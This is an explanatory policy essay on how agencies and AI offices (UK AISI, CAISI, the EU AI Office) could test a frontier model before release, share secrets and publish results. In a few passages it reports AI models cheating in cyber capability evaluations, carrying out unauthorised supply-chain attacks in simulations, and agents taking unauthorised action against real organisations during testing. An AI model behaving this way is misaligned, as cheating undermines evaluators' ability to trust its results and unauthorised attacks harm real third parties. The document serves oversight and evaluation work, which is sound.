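1. Before Model M's release, the agencies will find out whether it can break into well-defended networks, give substantial help with a biological weapon or reveal personal data.
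2. The testing centre will chair the panel and handle its communication with the developer. It will pass on the developer's answers within one working day.
3. The cybersecurity agency will run the exploit tests, the laboratory will run the biology tests and the data protection authority will run the privacy tests. Each will name its staff, with the necessary clearances, before access begins.
4. "Model M" means the exact weights and safeguards that the developer has identified to the panel. If the developer changes either, each agency will decide which of its tests to repeat.
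5. Each agency will write down what it would count as a serious finding before it sees any results.
6. All the agencies will get access on the same day. No agency has to show that a risk exists before it may test for it.
7. Each agency will pay its own staff, and the testing centre will pay for shared computing.
8. An agency that makes a serious finding will tell the others within 24 hours. The cybersecurity agency will then warn the owners of vulnerable software, the laboratory will alert the health ministry, or the data protection authority will deal with the leaked data.
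9. The final report will give each agency's findings in its own words, including any disagreements. An annex will set the deadlines and name the official who settles disputes.
10. This agreement does not limit any agency's legal powers. An agency that plans to use them against the developer will tell the panel first, unless the law or an urgent danger prevents this.
11. After release, the agency that asked for a safeguard will check that it still works and report any failure to the panel.
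12. The agencies will revise this agreement after each inspection and at least once a year.

The agencies will probably argue most about Clause 5, and they should do so early. If they cannot agree on what would be too dangerous while the question is hypothetical, they are unlikely to agree in the week before release, with the developer waiting for an answer.

Clause 10 is necessary because an independent regulator cannot promise to follow a panel's decision. Executive Order 13913 similarly leaves each agency free to make its own inquiries and negotiate with a company under its other powers. The clause's drawback is that the data protection authority could still order changes that make the other tests outdated. Advance notice would at least give the biologists a chance to finish a test or save their computing budget for the new version.

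Clause 8 covers the most likely emergencies but can't cover all of them. If Model M leaked a password, for instance, both the data protection authority and the cybersecurity agency would see the finding under the 24-hour rule, even if the agreement gave the job to the wrong one.

The agreement binds only the agencies, so where access is voluntary, the panel would need a separate contract with Model M's developer.

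### Signs that a panel is failing

An auditor should first measure the time from the developer's offer of access to the panel's final report, including any time the panel spent waiting for a complete file. If the official review took 25 days but the developer had offered access three months earlier, the panel was slow, even if its own statistics show only the 25 days.

The auditor should also ask the developer what the panel wanted. If the cybersecurity agency asked for a stricter classifier and the economics ministry asked for a looser one, the members have left the developer to deal with their disagreement. Nippon Steel may have been in a similar position, repeatedly revising its offer without learning what would be acceptable. But sometimes a company refuses to offer enough, so the auditor should read the panel's replies before blaming the panel.

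Frequent referrals to a minister or president are also a warning sign. A single referral may only mean that the case was hard, but if the agencies refer most cases, they may be using the rule to avoid unpopular decisions, and the tests will matter less than the politician's existing opinion.

Total hours of testing can be a misleading measure of a panel's work. Mehta proposes weighting hours by the tester's independence and depth of access, with an hour of full access counting as 1 and an hour of ordinary query access as 0.2. If three fully independent agencies each spent 100 hours querying Model M, their 300 hours would count as 60, while 100 hours of full access by one equally independent agency would count as 100. The exact figures mean little, because Mehta describes the weights as placeholders and query access is enough for some tests. The method would still reveal when a panel had added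 members without getting any of them better access to the model. Mehta also suggests discounting hours spent repeating other testers' work.

The clearest sign that a joint panel is failing is a serious finding that nobody acted on. The auditor could choose five findings from past inspections and ask who received each one, when, and what they did. If the biologists reported a danger and every other member assumed the chair was handling it, the panel has the same problem as a government with no panel, despite the time its members spend in meetings.

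## A specialised AI office

A specialised AI office employs its own testers, whereas a joint panel has to borrow testers from agencies that have other work for them. Britain, the United States and the EU have each set up such an office since 2023, but the three differ so much in legal power that Model M's developer could lawfully refuse inspection by two of them.

### UK AISI: well funded, but without legal power

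Britain's science ministry, DSIT (2025), allocated £66 million to UK AISI for the financial year 2025/26. In its later plans, DSIT set aside £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. Inflation will reduce what that buys, while testing will probably become more expensive. UK AISI has found that AI agents can solve harder tasks when given more computing power, so a tester who limits computing power to save money may underestimate what a model can do.

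The money pays for an unusually large team. The institute has more than 100 technical staff and access agreements with the major frontier developers, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025 to 2026. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and the institute has also studied whether chatbots misinform voters and whether models would sabotage safety research.

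All of this depends on the developers' consent. Model M's developer would probably cooperate, since its main competitors do. But it could offer the institute a few days with the finished model instead of several weeks, and the institute would have to accept.

A cyber evaluation that UK AISI published on 1 December 2026 shows what in-house testers can do. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. Designers of such tests often plant a weakness for the model to find, but AISI planted none. Its testers considered how an attacker might approach the network, reviewed its security design, and then set three OpenAI models to attack it with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke in on every completed run without human help, while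 the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, counted 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Sol's failure suggests that the network was not simply easy. However, nobody was defending it, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a real company with an alert security team might do better against them. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect how the models perform with their safeguards on, which is how the public uses them.

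The National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now. OpenAI had already released both models, and UK AISI could not have ordered it to wait.

### CAISI's budget and record

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists CAISI's existing base as $11 million and requests another $16 million, for a total of $27 million. News reports give different figures for its existing funding. An Associated Press story carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put it at $10 million a year, while CNN's Gold, in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, put it at less than $15 million.

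The lower figure probably comes from Congress. Its explanatory statement for fiscal year 2026 provided "up to $10,000,000" to expand NIST's AI work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill*. Members of the House used the same figure in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which asked for full funding for CAISI. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put the request at $28 million instead of $27 million, apparently because they measured the increase from the 2026 budget before adjusting it for inflation. Fiscal year 2027 began in October, but the Associated Press still reported the old allocation in November.

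This money pays for a US staff of roughly 30, about a third the size of UK AISI's, according to Gold. The requested increase would add 34 posts and put $11 million into rapid testing and $5 million into research and published evaluations.

CAISI has reached agreements with five developers. It signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It signed the other three, with Google, Microsoft and xAI, in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

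Forty evaluations is a respectable number for such a small office, but NIST did not explain what it counts as an evaluation. One could be a month spent testing a version of a model without safeguards, and another a few days of questions about a single ability. NIST expects CAISI to publish only four evaluation reports in fiscal year 2027 without the budget increase, and eight with it. If CAISI completed its 40 evaluations between August 2024 and May 2026, it averaged about 23 a year. At that rate, four reports would cover roughly one in six.

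CAISI has a second job, to help American AI succeed. Of the five focus areas that NIST (2026) listed in March, two concern the adoption of American AI, one concerns competition with China, and two concern security. An office with both jobs might hesitate to publish a damaging result about an American model, especially if a Chinese competitor was about to release its own model.

### What the EU AI Office can do

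The EU AI Office has the legal power that the other two lack. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission entrusts this work to the Office. A national regulator that suspected a problem with Model M could ask the Commission to use its powers but could not enforce these rules itself.

Under Article 90, the scientific panel can prompt the Office to act by sending it a "qualified alert". The panel may do this if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category but has not been placed there, and it must give its reasons. The panel has 60 independent experts and had recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

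The Office would normally start with documents. Article 91 lets the Commission request the records that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. Before making a request, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, a formal conversation about what the Office wants and why. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline.

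Article 92 requires the Office to consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, before evaluating a model (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, to carry out the evaluation, so the Office does not need its own virologist to test Model M's laboratory answers.

After a bad result, Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a developer comply with its obligations, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level. The developer may offer commitments during a structured dialogue. If the Commission is satisfied, it can make them binding and close the matter, which would often be quicker than arguing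 over an order.

A developer that deliberately or negligently breaks the rules, refuses access or ignores a requested measure risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If Model M's developer had a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the percentage is lower than under the GDPR (4%) or the Digital Services Act (6%), the EU's law on online platforms. But the Commission imposes these fines itself, which avoids the uneven enforcement across 27 countries that has slowed the GDPR.

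The Office has had these powers since August. According to the law firm WSGR, it prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if those fail. It does not appear to have opened a formal evaluation of any model, at least not publicly. ENISA's tests do not count as one, because ENISA has no power of its own under Article 92.

Four months is too short to conclude that the powers have no effect. A developer that expects a formal request may hand over the same documents voluntarily, so the power can work without being used. But an outsider cannot distinguish this from an Office that asks informally and accepts whatever it receives. The Office has at least opened other sources of information. People who work with developers can report violations through a secure whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on a model have their own channel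 for complaints.

### Systems built by the model's own provider

The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a product built on one or more models. A chatbot that runs on Model M, for example, is a system. National authorities supervise most systems, but Article 75 makes an exception for those whose provider also developed the underlying model.

The original Article 75 already let the AI Office monitor and supervise these systems with all the powers of a national market surveillance authority. But it did not clearly remove them from the national authorities' control, so both might have investigated the same chatbot. In July the Digital Omnibus made the Office's power exclusive for many of these systems, though not for those used in the administration of justice. According to the European Commission, the Office also supervises AI systems integrated into very large online platforms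 and search engines.

Suppose Model M's developer sells a chatbot built on the model, and a Spanish bank builds its own customer assistant on it too. Neither tells customers that they are talking to a machine, which breaks the Act's transparency rules. The AI Office would handle the developer's chatbot and a Spanish authority the bank's assistant, even though the fault was the same. This split is reasonable if the bank's own settings caused the problem in its assistant. If the model caused it, the two authorities would need to notice that they had the same case.

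The change also lets the Office trace a fault from a model's weights to the developer's own product without asking 27 countries for help. But a national authority that knows its country's schools and employers well loses power over the chatbots people there use most.

In a January 2026 joint opinion on the Commission's proposal, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked lawmakers to define the Office's new role clearly and keep it from overlapping with the Supervisor's independent oversight of AI in EU institutions. The AI Office is part of the Commission, one of those institutions, so it might otherwise have been responsible for checking any use of Model M's chatbot by its own colleagues. The division of work the Commission announced in August left that job with the Supervisor.

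If the developer's chatbot revealed a private address, a national data protection authority could still investigate the leak, whatever the AI Office thought of the chatbot.

### The three offices compared

| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | None over a release | None over a release | Can demand documents and access, impose fines, and restrict or recall a model (since August 2026) |
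| Access | Voluntary agreements with the major developers (2025/26) | Voluntary agreements with five developers (May 2026) | Dialogue first, then requests backed by fines |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff (2025/26) | Roughly 30 (mid-2026); 34 more posts requested for 2027 | More than 125 of all kinds (2025); 60 outside experts on the scientific panel (August 2026) |
| Budget | £66 million (2025/26); £60 million (2026/27) | $11 million (2026); $27 million requested for 2027 | Part of the Commission's budget |
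| Domains | Cyber, chemistry and biology, loss of control, persuasion | Cyber, biosecurity, chemical weapons | Cyber, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, manipulation, fundamental rights |
| Publication | Frequent; latest cyber evaluation in December 2026 | Had stopped by November 2026 | No formal evaluation published so far |
| Independence | Part of a government ministry | Part of the Commerce Department, with informal reporting to the White House (November 2026) | Part of the European Commission |

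The row on domains lists what UK AISI and CAISI test or focus on, but for the EU AI Office it lists the risks that the law requires developers to address. The Office may have tested very little in some of those fields.

The staff figures are not quite comparable, because the Commission's count of more than 125 people includes lawyers, economists and policy staff. The number who could test Model M must be considerably smaller. The budgets are easier to compare. The Associated Press calculated that CAISI receives about one-eighth as much funding as UK AISI, although most frontier developers are American.

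None of the three is independent in the way a data protection authority is. Each belongs to a body that has political leaders and also aims to grow its AI industry.

The table also suggests that legal power and technical skill do not always go together. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. The assessment used public information, so it may have missed classified testing. Still, a government would probably find it quicker to announce an office than to hire people who can break into a network.

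### Why put the testers in one office

Much of the skill needed to test a frontier model is the same whatever the danger. UK AISI's finding about computing power came from its general work on AI agents, and it matters as much for laboratory tasks as for hacking tasks. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A biologist unaware of this might accept a high score on virology problems without checking whether the model had found the answers somewhere. If the biology and cyber teams worked in one office, the biologist would probably hear about the cheating before designing the test.

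A single office can also find dangers that agencies focused on one domain might miss. In October UK AISI tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. Some developers try to keep such tools safe by restricting who can use them, but those restrictions offer little protection if an agent can rebuild the tools. A cybersecurity agency would have had little reason to run this test, and a biology laboratory might not have had the software engineers to do it. If Model M is good at both code and biology, someone should test what it can do when it combines them.

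The same team can also track successive models. UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same network, so it could tell that the newer model was far better. An agency that starts from nothing with each model has no earlier scores for comparison, so it may not know whether a new one is alarming.

Government testers can also check some things that private evaluators cannot. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that it is difficult for anyone but the government to measure whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. This supports government testing, but not necessarily by a specialised office, since the NSA could also do it.

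### Objections to a single office

The most obvious objection is that a small office cannot know enough about every domain. The 34 posts that NIST wants to add at CAISI include five AI evaluations scientists and two senior cyber offence specialists, but none has biology or chemistry in its job title, though the two "physical scientists" might be chemists. NIST answers that evaluators from across the government can take part in CAISI's tests. UK AISI similarly worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, and the EU can appoint outside experts.

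Borrowing specialists works, but it brings back part of the problem with a panel, because the office depends on another agency's biologists being available when it needs them. An office with enough money can answer the objection better by hiring its own. UK AISI, for example, has published specialised research on whether filtering the training data of openly available protein models makes them safer. It found the method effective but possibly not durable against fine-tuning. The objection is therefore quite strong against an office with $11 million but much weaker against one with £60 million.

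A second worry is that the office will become too close to the developers. Many people who can test a frontier model learned how at a frontier developer. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, according to AISI. People also move in the other direction, and a tester who hopes to work for Model M's developer has a reason to be lenient. *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute that became CAISI, later joined Anthropic. Senior technical posts at CAISI pay about $169,000, according to NIST's budget, and frontier developers pay experienced researchers far more.

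Excluding everyone with industry experience would leave the office with few good testers, so some of this risk is unavoidable. UK AISI's record is fairly reassuring. In September the institute published the unfavourable finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. However, outsiders cannot tell from published results what an office decided not to publish. A waiting period before testers may join a developer they have inspected would help, though it would also make hiring harder.

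Voluntary access creates a similar pressure even if every tester is honest. Gary McGraw, who heads a non-profit institute for machine-learning security, told Goldman that 23 security risks in large language models lie inside a "black box" that the vendors themselves manage. An office that needs a vendor's goodwill to examine those risks may decide not to ask. The EU AI Office has less reason to hold back because it can demand access.

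Political control is harder to guard against. CAISI's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press, and critics fear that its findings could be altered or muted to please the industry. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the company Humane Intelligence, told Goldman that evaluations could become "another political tool". Others in the Associated Press story say that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. That may well be true, but a bigger office whose results depend on a politician's approval could do more damage than a small one, because more people would trust it.

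Moving the tests to another ministry would not prevent political pressure, since a minister could also pressure the NSA or a panel. A law requiring the office to publish a summary of every evaluation within, say, 60 days would help more. The office could leave out only details that would help an attacker. Politicians could still weaken such a law, but they would have to do so in public.

Another objection is that testing a model does not reveal the harm people suffer from using it. When the British government gave UK AISI its present name, it said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*. CAISI concentrates on national security. In January 2026, when manipulated sexual images made with Grok appeared on X, the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU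 begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Timing partly explains the Grok case, because the AI Office could not yet enforce the rules for models, and the AI Act's own ban on systems that generate such images began only in December 2026. The amended Article 75 also gives the Office power over many finished products. But the general point is right, because a tester cannot learn from Model M's weights how a hospital will connect it to patient records. A specialised office is the right body to judge what a model can do, but it is a poor substitute for the regulators who know the settings where people use it. Rob van der Veer, who founded an online project on AI security, advised Goldman's readers to test models but "design the system as if the model can still fail".

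The testing itself is also dangerous. During a routine cyber evaluation at UK AISI, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed this, investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, and reported in October that it had tightened its security but still had work to do. If one office runs every dangerous test, one mistake there can be serious. Even so, one laboratory is probably easier to secure properly than four, and an agency that rarely tests AI models might not have noticed what the agents were doing.

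### Model M at the EU AI Office

With 30 days left, the Office should already know about Model M from the developer's notification. But because the Act's definition excludes models still in development, the developer could argue that the Commission cannot demand an evaluation under Article 92 until Model M goes on the market.

The Office would avoid this argument if it could persuade the developer to cooperate. It would open a technical compliance dialogue on the first day and ask for the developer's test results and a version of the model without safeguards. If the developer agreed after a week, about 16 working days would remain, fewer than the 20 that the Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations. The Office would have to prioritise its tests, and would probably start with the software exploits and the laboratory answers, since both could cause large-scale harm.

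ENISA could help with the exploits, and the scientific panel could help with the biology if any of its 60 experts had the right background. The Office would treat the leaked addresses mainly as evidence about the training data, and a national data protection authority would decide whether the leak broke the GDPR. The national supervisor would handle the drafting tool for courts.

If the developer refused to cooperate, the Office would probably have to wait for the release. It might then allow two weeks for a document request, a week to consult the Board, a week of dialogue about access, four weeks of testing and two weeks to agree on measures. These durations are guesses, but they add up to ten weeks, and anyone could use Model M during that time unless the Commission had grounds for emergency action.

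Suppose the tests then showed that Model M could break into well-defended networks and that its classifiers were easy to get around. The Commission could request better classifiers, or restrict the model to companies that defend networks. If the developer ran Model M on its own servers, it could make either change quickly, and it could recall the model by switching it off. If it had published the weights, thousands of people might have copied them by the tenth week, and the Commission could not recover those copies by issuing an order.

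The EU could fix much of this by letting the Office demand access from the day it receives the notification. Developers would reasonably object that an unfinished model keeps changing, so the Office might spend its time testing a version nobody will use. The Office would need to repeat its most important tests on the final version, but by then its computers, specialists and security arrangements would be ready, and it could spend the last few days testing instead of negotiating.

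## Sharing access, secrets and test results

Whichever body inspects Model M, the developer will want to give access only once, but the people testing it need different things. The cyber testers need a version without safeguards and a mock network for it to attack. The biologists need the same version and a secure place to store its answers. The data protection authority cares more about the training records, and the courts need the finished drafting tool, which may not exist until months after the model's release.

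The developer could meet most of these needs with one test environment on its own servers, where each team can access only the parts it needs. Everyone would then test the same weights. Sharing the results is harder because one page of the biologists' notes might contain classified information, a trade secret and a real person's address, each governed by different rules.

### Clearances and secret methods

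To read classified material, an American official must hold a security clearance, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know", meaning that the official's work requires that particular information. A clearance can take months, so a virologist who applied on the day Model M arrived would probably get one only after the model's release. The Energy Department has its own clearances, called Q and L, so even its cleared scientists may face paperwork before they can work at another agency.

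The inspector should therefore arrange security clearances, including for one or two people at the data protection authority, before any model arrives. Without cleared staff, that authority would have to rely on the cyber agency's account of anything classified.

Secret methods make decisions harder to justify. The government will share its classified threshold for a covered frontier model with developers and researchers only when it thinks this appropriate, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). If Commerce restricted Model M because of its score, the developer would struggle to show that the test was wrong.

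Intelligence agencies have a partial solution called a tear line. Analysts put the sensitive details above the line and write a shorter version below it for readers with lower clearances or none. The NSA could report below the line that Model M broke into well-defended networks without help, and keep the techniques and the names of the networks above it.

Even short summaries can together reveal a secret. Suppose the NSA published every model's benchmark score and whether the model was covered. If a model that scored 58 was not covered and one that scored 61 was, everyone would know that the threshold lay between those scores, and a developer could aim for 58. To keep the threshold secret, the NSA could publish the scores or the decisions, but not both.

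### Trade secrets

The developer's biggest worry is that someone will steal the weights, though it will also want to protect its training methods and customer list. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the voluntary American framework of August 2026 requires high-security storage for models during the 30-day review, limits which employees can use them and calls for detailed logs of who does. The logs are more important because officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, and a leak could come from any of them.

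EU law, by contrast, lets the Commission require the provider to switch off its own logging during a test. The two rules work well together because the government should record what its staff do with Model M, but the developer should not see the test questions. If it did, it could train the next version to answer those questions safely without teaching it anything more general.

Axios also reported that officials encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to the version they would release. The government then holds fewer secret prototypes and tests something people will use, but the developer has less time to fix the problems testers find.

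### Personal data and evidence for another purpose

Every privacy test that succeeds in extracting personal data puts that data in the inspector's files. If a cyber tester finds a private address while looking for exploits, the tester should replace it with a code in the notes and send the original only to the data protection authority. The tester should treat the prompt that produced the address with the same care, since anyone who has it may be able to get the address again.

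Some outputs are illegal even to possess, which creates a problem for anyone checking that a system complies with the EU's ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The recitals of the EU's July amendment state that the ban should not prevent red-teaming to check compliance where national law provides a defence. A testing team working in several countries would have to check the law in each one before it started.

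Authorities also face limits on how they can use evidence that another body collected. Under EU data protection law, an authority generally cannot reuse personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one for which it was collected, unless another law allows it. If one of Model M's leaked records suggested that someone had evaded tax, the cyber agency could not simply forward the record to the tax office.

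In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about cyber threats with the government, and generally bars the government from using that information to regulate their lawful activities. GOLD EAGLE, the Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws, relies on this law, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). Companies would report fewer threats if each report could start a case against them. But the restriction also means that a regulator could learn of a problem with Model M and be unable to use the report.

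The authorities should label each piece of evidence with the legal power used to obtain it. If the data protection authority might fine Model M's developer, it should repeat the important extraction tests under its own powers instead of relying on the cyber agency's results. Repeating them might take a day or two, much less time than the developer's lawyers could spend disputing evidence from another agency.

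### Articles 77 and 78 of the AI Act

Article 78 sets the AI Act's confidentiality rules for the Commission, the national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that certify high-risk systems and anyone else involved in applying the Act. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they must protect trade secrets, including source code, except in certain cases that the EU's trade secrets directive allows, such as revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. They must also protect national security, legal proceedings, classified information and the effectiveness of inspections. The duty to keep inspections effective gives the AI Office a good reason to keep its test questions secret even when they contain nothing dangerous. According to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, the rules are meant to help authorities trust each other enough to cooperate.

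Under paragraph 2, authorities may request only strictly necessary data and must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. The AI Office could therefore ask for the parts of Model M's training data that might contain addresses, but it would struggle to justify copying the whole dataset in case it became useful later.

None of this stops authorities from sharing what they find. Paragraph 4, reproduced by DATUREX, preserves their rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. Paragraph 5 lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the EU if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. This may not cover UK AISI and CAISI, the two foreign bodies that know most about testing Model M. Neither regulates anyone, so it is doubtful whether either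 counts as a "regulatory authority".

Article 77 is for bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. In the original 2024 text, they can request documents that the Act requires companies to keep about the high-risk uses in Annex III, if they need them to do their job. If the documents are not enough to tell whether someone has broken the law on fundamental rights, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. The confidentiality rules in Article 78 cover whatever the body receives.

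Suppose an equality body suspects that the court drafting tool built on Model M treats foreign litigants worse. It could ask for the tool's documentation, including any tests for bias. If the developer had never tested for bias by nationality, the equality body could request a test in which the tool drafts rulings on cases that differ only in the parties' nationalities. It would have no claim under Article 77 to Model M's exploit results, which have nothing to do with the tool's use in court. This limit is sensible because every extra copy of those results is a security risk.

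The equality body might have to wait, however, because much of the documentation may not exist until the postponed high-risk requirements apply. The Commission's proposal for the July amendment would also have sent Article 77 requests through the market surveillance authority, so anyone drafting a request should start from the amended text, such as the marked-up version in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

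### A report in three parts

An inspector can deal with most of these rules by writing one report in three versions: a classified annex, a version for regulators and a public summary. The AI Act already works somewhat like this for developers' documents. Under Article 53, which Margoni and King (2026) describe as a "tiered transparency architecture", authorities get detailed technical documentation, companies that build on the model get the information they need to use it, and the public gets a summary of the training content.

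For Model M, the three versions might contain the following.

| Subject | Classified annex | Version for regulators | Public summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software exploits | Working exploits; the networks attacked; the benchmark score | Kinds of network it broke into; success rate; help it needed | Whether it can break into well-defended networks, and how often it did so in tests |
| Laboratory answers | Questions, answers and the specialists' marks | Whether it gave substantial help, and to people with how much training | Whether it gives substantial help beyond public sources |
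| Safeguards | Working jailbreaks | Time and skill needed to get past them | Whether testers got past them, and how long it took |
| Leaked addresses | Usually nothing | Number and type of records; methods used | That the model leaks personal data, and what the developer has done about it |
| Court drafting | Usually nothing | Error rates; results for hidden instructions | The same results, without instructions that someone could copy |

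The annex would go to the cyber agency, the cleared biologists and the officials who can restrict a release. The developer should get the jailbreaks that worked on its own model, so it can fix them, but not the full set of test questions. The data protection authority and the judiciary would get the regulators' version. The data protection authority would also get the leaked addresses in a separate file, since nobody else needs them.

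The owners of vulnerable software do not fit into any of these groups. If Model M can break into a company's file server, the company needs to know about the flaw, but probably no one there has a clearance. The cyber agency should send the company the technical details immediately, and can do so without naming the model that found the flaw.

Officials can abuse a tiered report by putting embarrassing findings in the annex and calling them dangerous. Writing the public summary first would help, because anyone who wanted to move a sentence into a more secret version would then have to give a reason and a date for reconsidering the decision. An auditor with a security clearance should also compare the finished versions. If the public summary describes Model M's safeguards as strong while the annex contains a jailbreak that took ten minutes to find, the summary is misleading even if every sentence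 in it is true.

### How much to publish

Publication lets outsiders find mistakes. For example, UK AISI disclosed the setup error in its Zero Energy test, so readers could adjust their conclusions. If the report had been secret, only a few officials would have seen the error, and they might have had no reason to question the result. Publication also protects a tester's reputation, because outsiders can see whether the tester ever criticises a powerful developer.

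Senator Ted Budd wrote to two senior White House officials in June 2026, after reports that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. He argued that open results help other researchers and the companies that build models and benchmarks (Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and accepted the need to protect infrastructure, but asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

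Budd's main example was CAISI's work on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models CAISI had found to have serious security weaknesses. The public report was useful, but this was an easy case because DeepSeek publishes its weights. Outsiders can repeat many of the tests, and CAISI does not need DeepSeek's goodwill to see its next model. A report on Model M before release would involve an American company's secrets and model abilities that few outsiders could check.

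The argument for secrecy is strongest for details that someone could use directly. A working exploit helps attackers until the software's owner fixes the flaw and users install the patch. A would-be attacker could use a list of the laboratory problems that Model M solved to decide which model to use and what to ask it. Publishing the test questions would also make them much less useful, because developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident.

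Many of these dangers fade, however. The cyber agency could publish an exploit a few months after most users had installed the patch, when it would mainly help defenders and researchers. Dangerous biological information stays dangerous for longer, because nobody can patch the human body the way they patch software. The inspector should set a separate review date for each kind of secret instead of one date for the whole report.

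The Federation of American Scientists has proposed using outside assessors, on the model of FedRAMP, the US programme for approving cloud services. This would be a compromise, because assessors with clearances could look for errors in the benchmark without anyone publishing it, but the public would still have to trust them. The assessors should at least state publicly whether they found the method sound and whether the NSA accepted their corrections.

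On balance, the inspector should publish what Model M can do, how well its safeguards held and roughly how the tests worked, but keep the exploits, laboratory answers and test questions secret. The public would then know enough to judge the release decision, and an attacker would learn little except that Model M is very capable, which the developer would probably advertise anyway.

### The American framework and the lawsuit over it

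The American framework raises the more basic question of whether the government should publish the rules of an inspection as well as its results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the White House finished it in early August. On 4 August, officials went through it with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it, which left other companies, researchers and American allies unsure what it contained. Some smaller developers were unhappy about this, according to Fortune (2026).

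A White House official defended the decision to Axios, saying that even if something is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Many unclassified government documents are not publicized, but that is a weak reason to hide rules that determine who gets first access to the most powerful models.

People briefed on the framework told Axios that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. "National security risks" might cover Model M's laboratory answers, which the executive order's cyber threshold does not. The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. If Model M's developer planned to publish its weights, the model would apparently fall outside the review, although users could then remove its safeguards.

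On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act to request records about the framework and GOLD EAGLE. On 1 September, it sued four government bodies, including the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Treasury. It argued that the executive order classifies only the benchmarking method, and that the framework appeared to be unclassified because officials had reportedly said so and shown it to private companies. It asked for the records by the end of September, while Congress was deciding whether to renew the 2015 law that GOLD EAGLE depends on.

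Other groups wanted publication too. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right signed a letter to the president on 9 September, Semafor reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepted that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. The request was modest, since the White House could have met it by publishing the framework with the sensitive passages blacked out.

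In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records. The government still refused to release anything, despite an agreement with the group that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists them and the government's reasons:

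| Records | Pages | Reasons for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; the 2015 cyber law; privileged advice and deliberation |
| A draft executive order from May, cited as the record of legal authority | 7 | Privileged advice and deliberation |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming approved trusted partners | 46 | National security; the 2015 cyber law; confidential business information |

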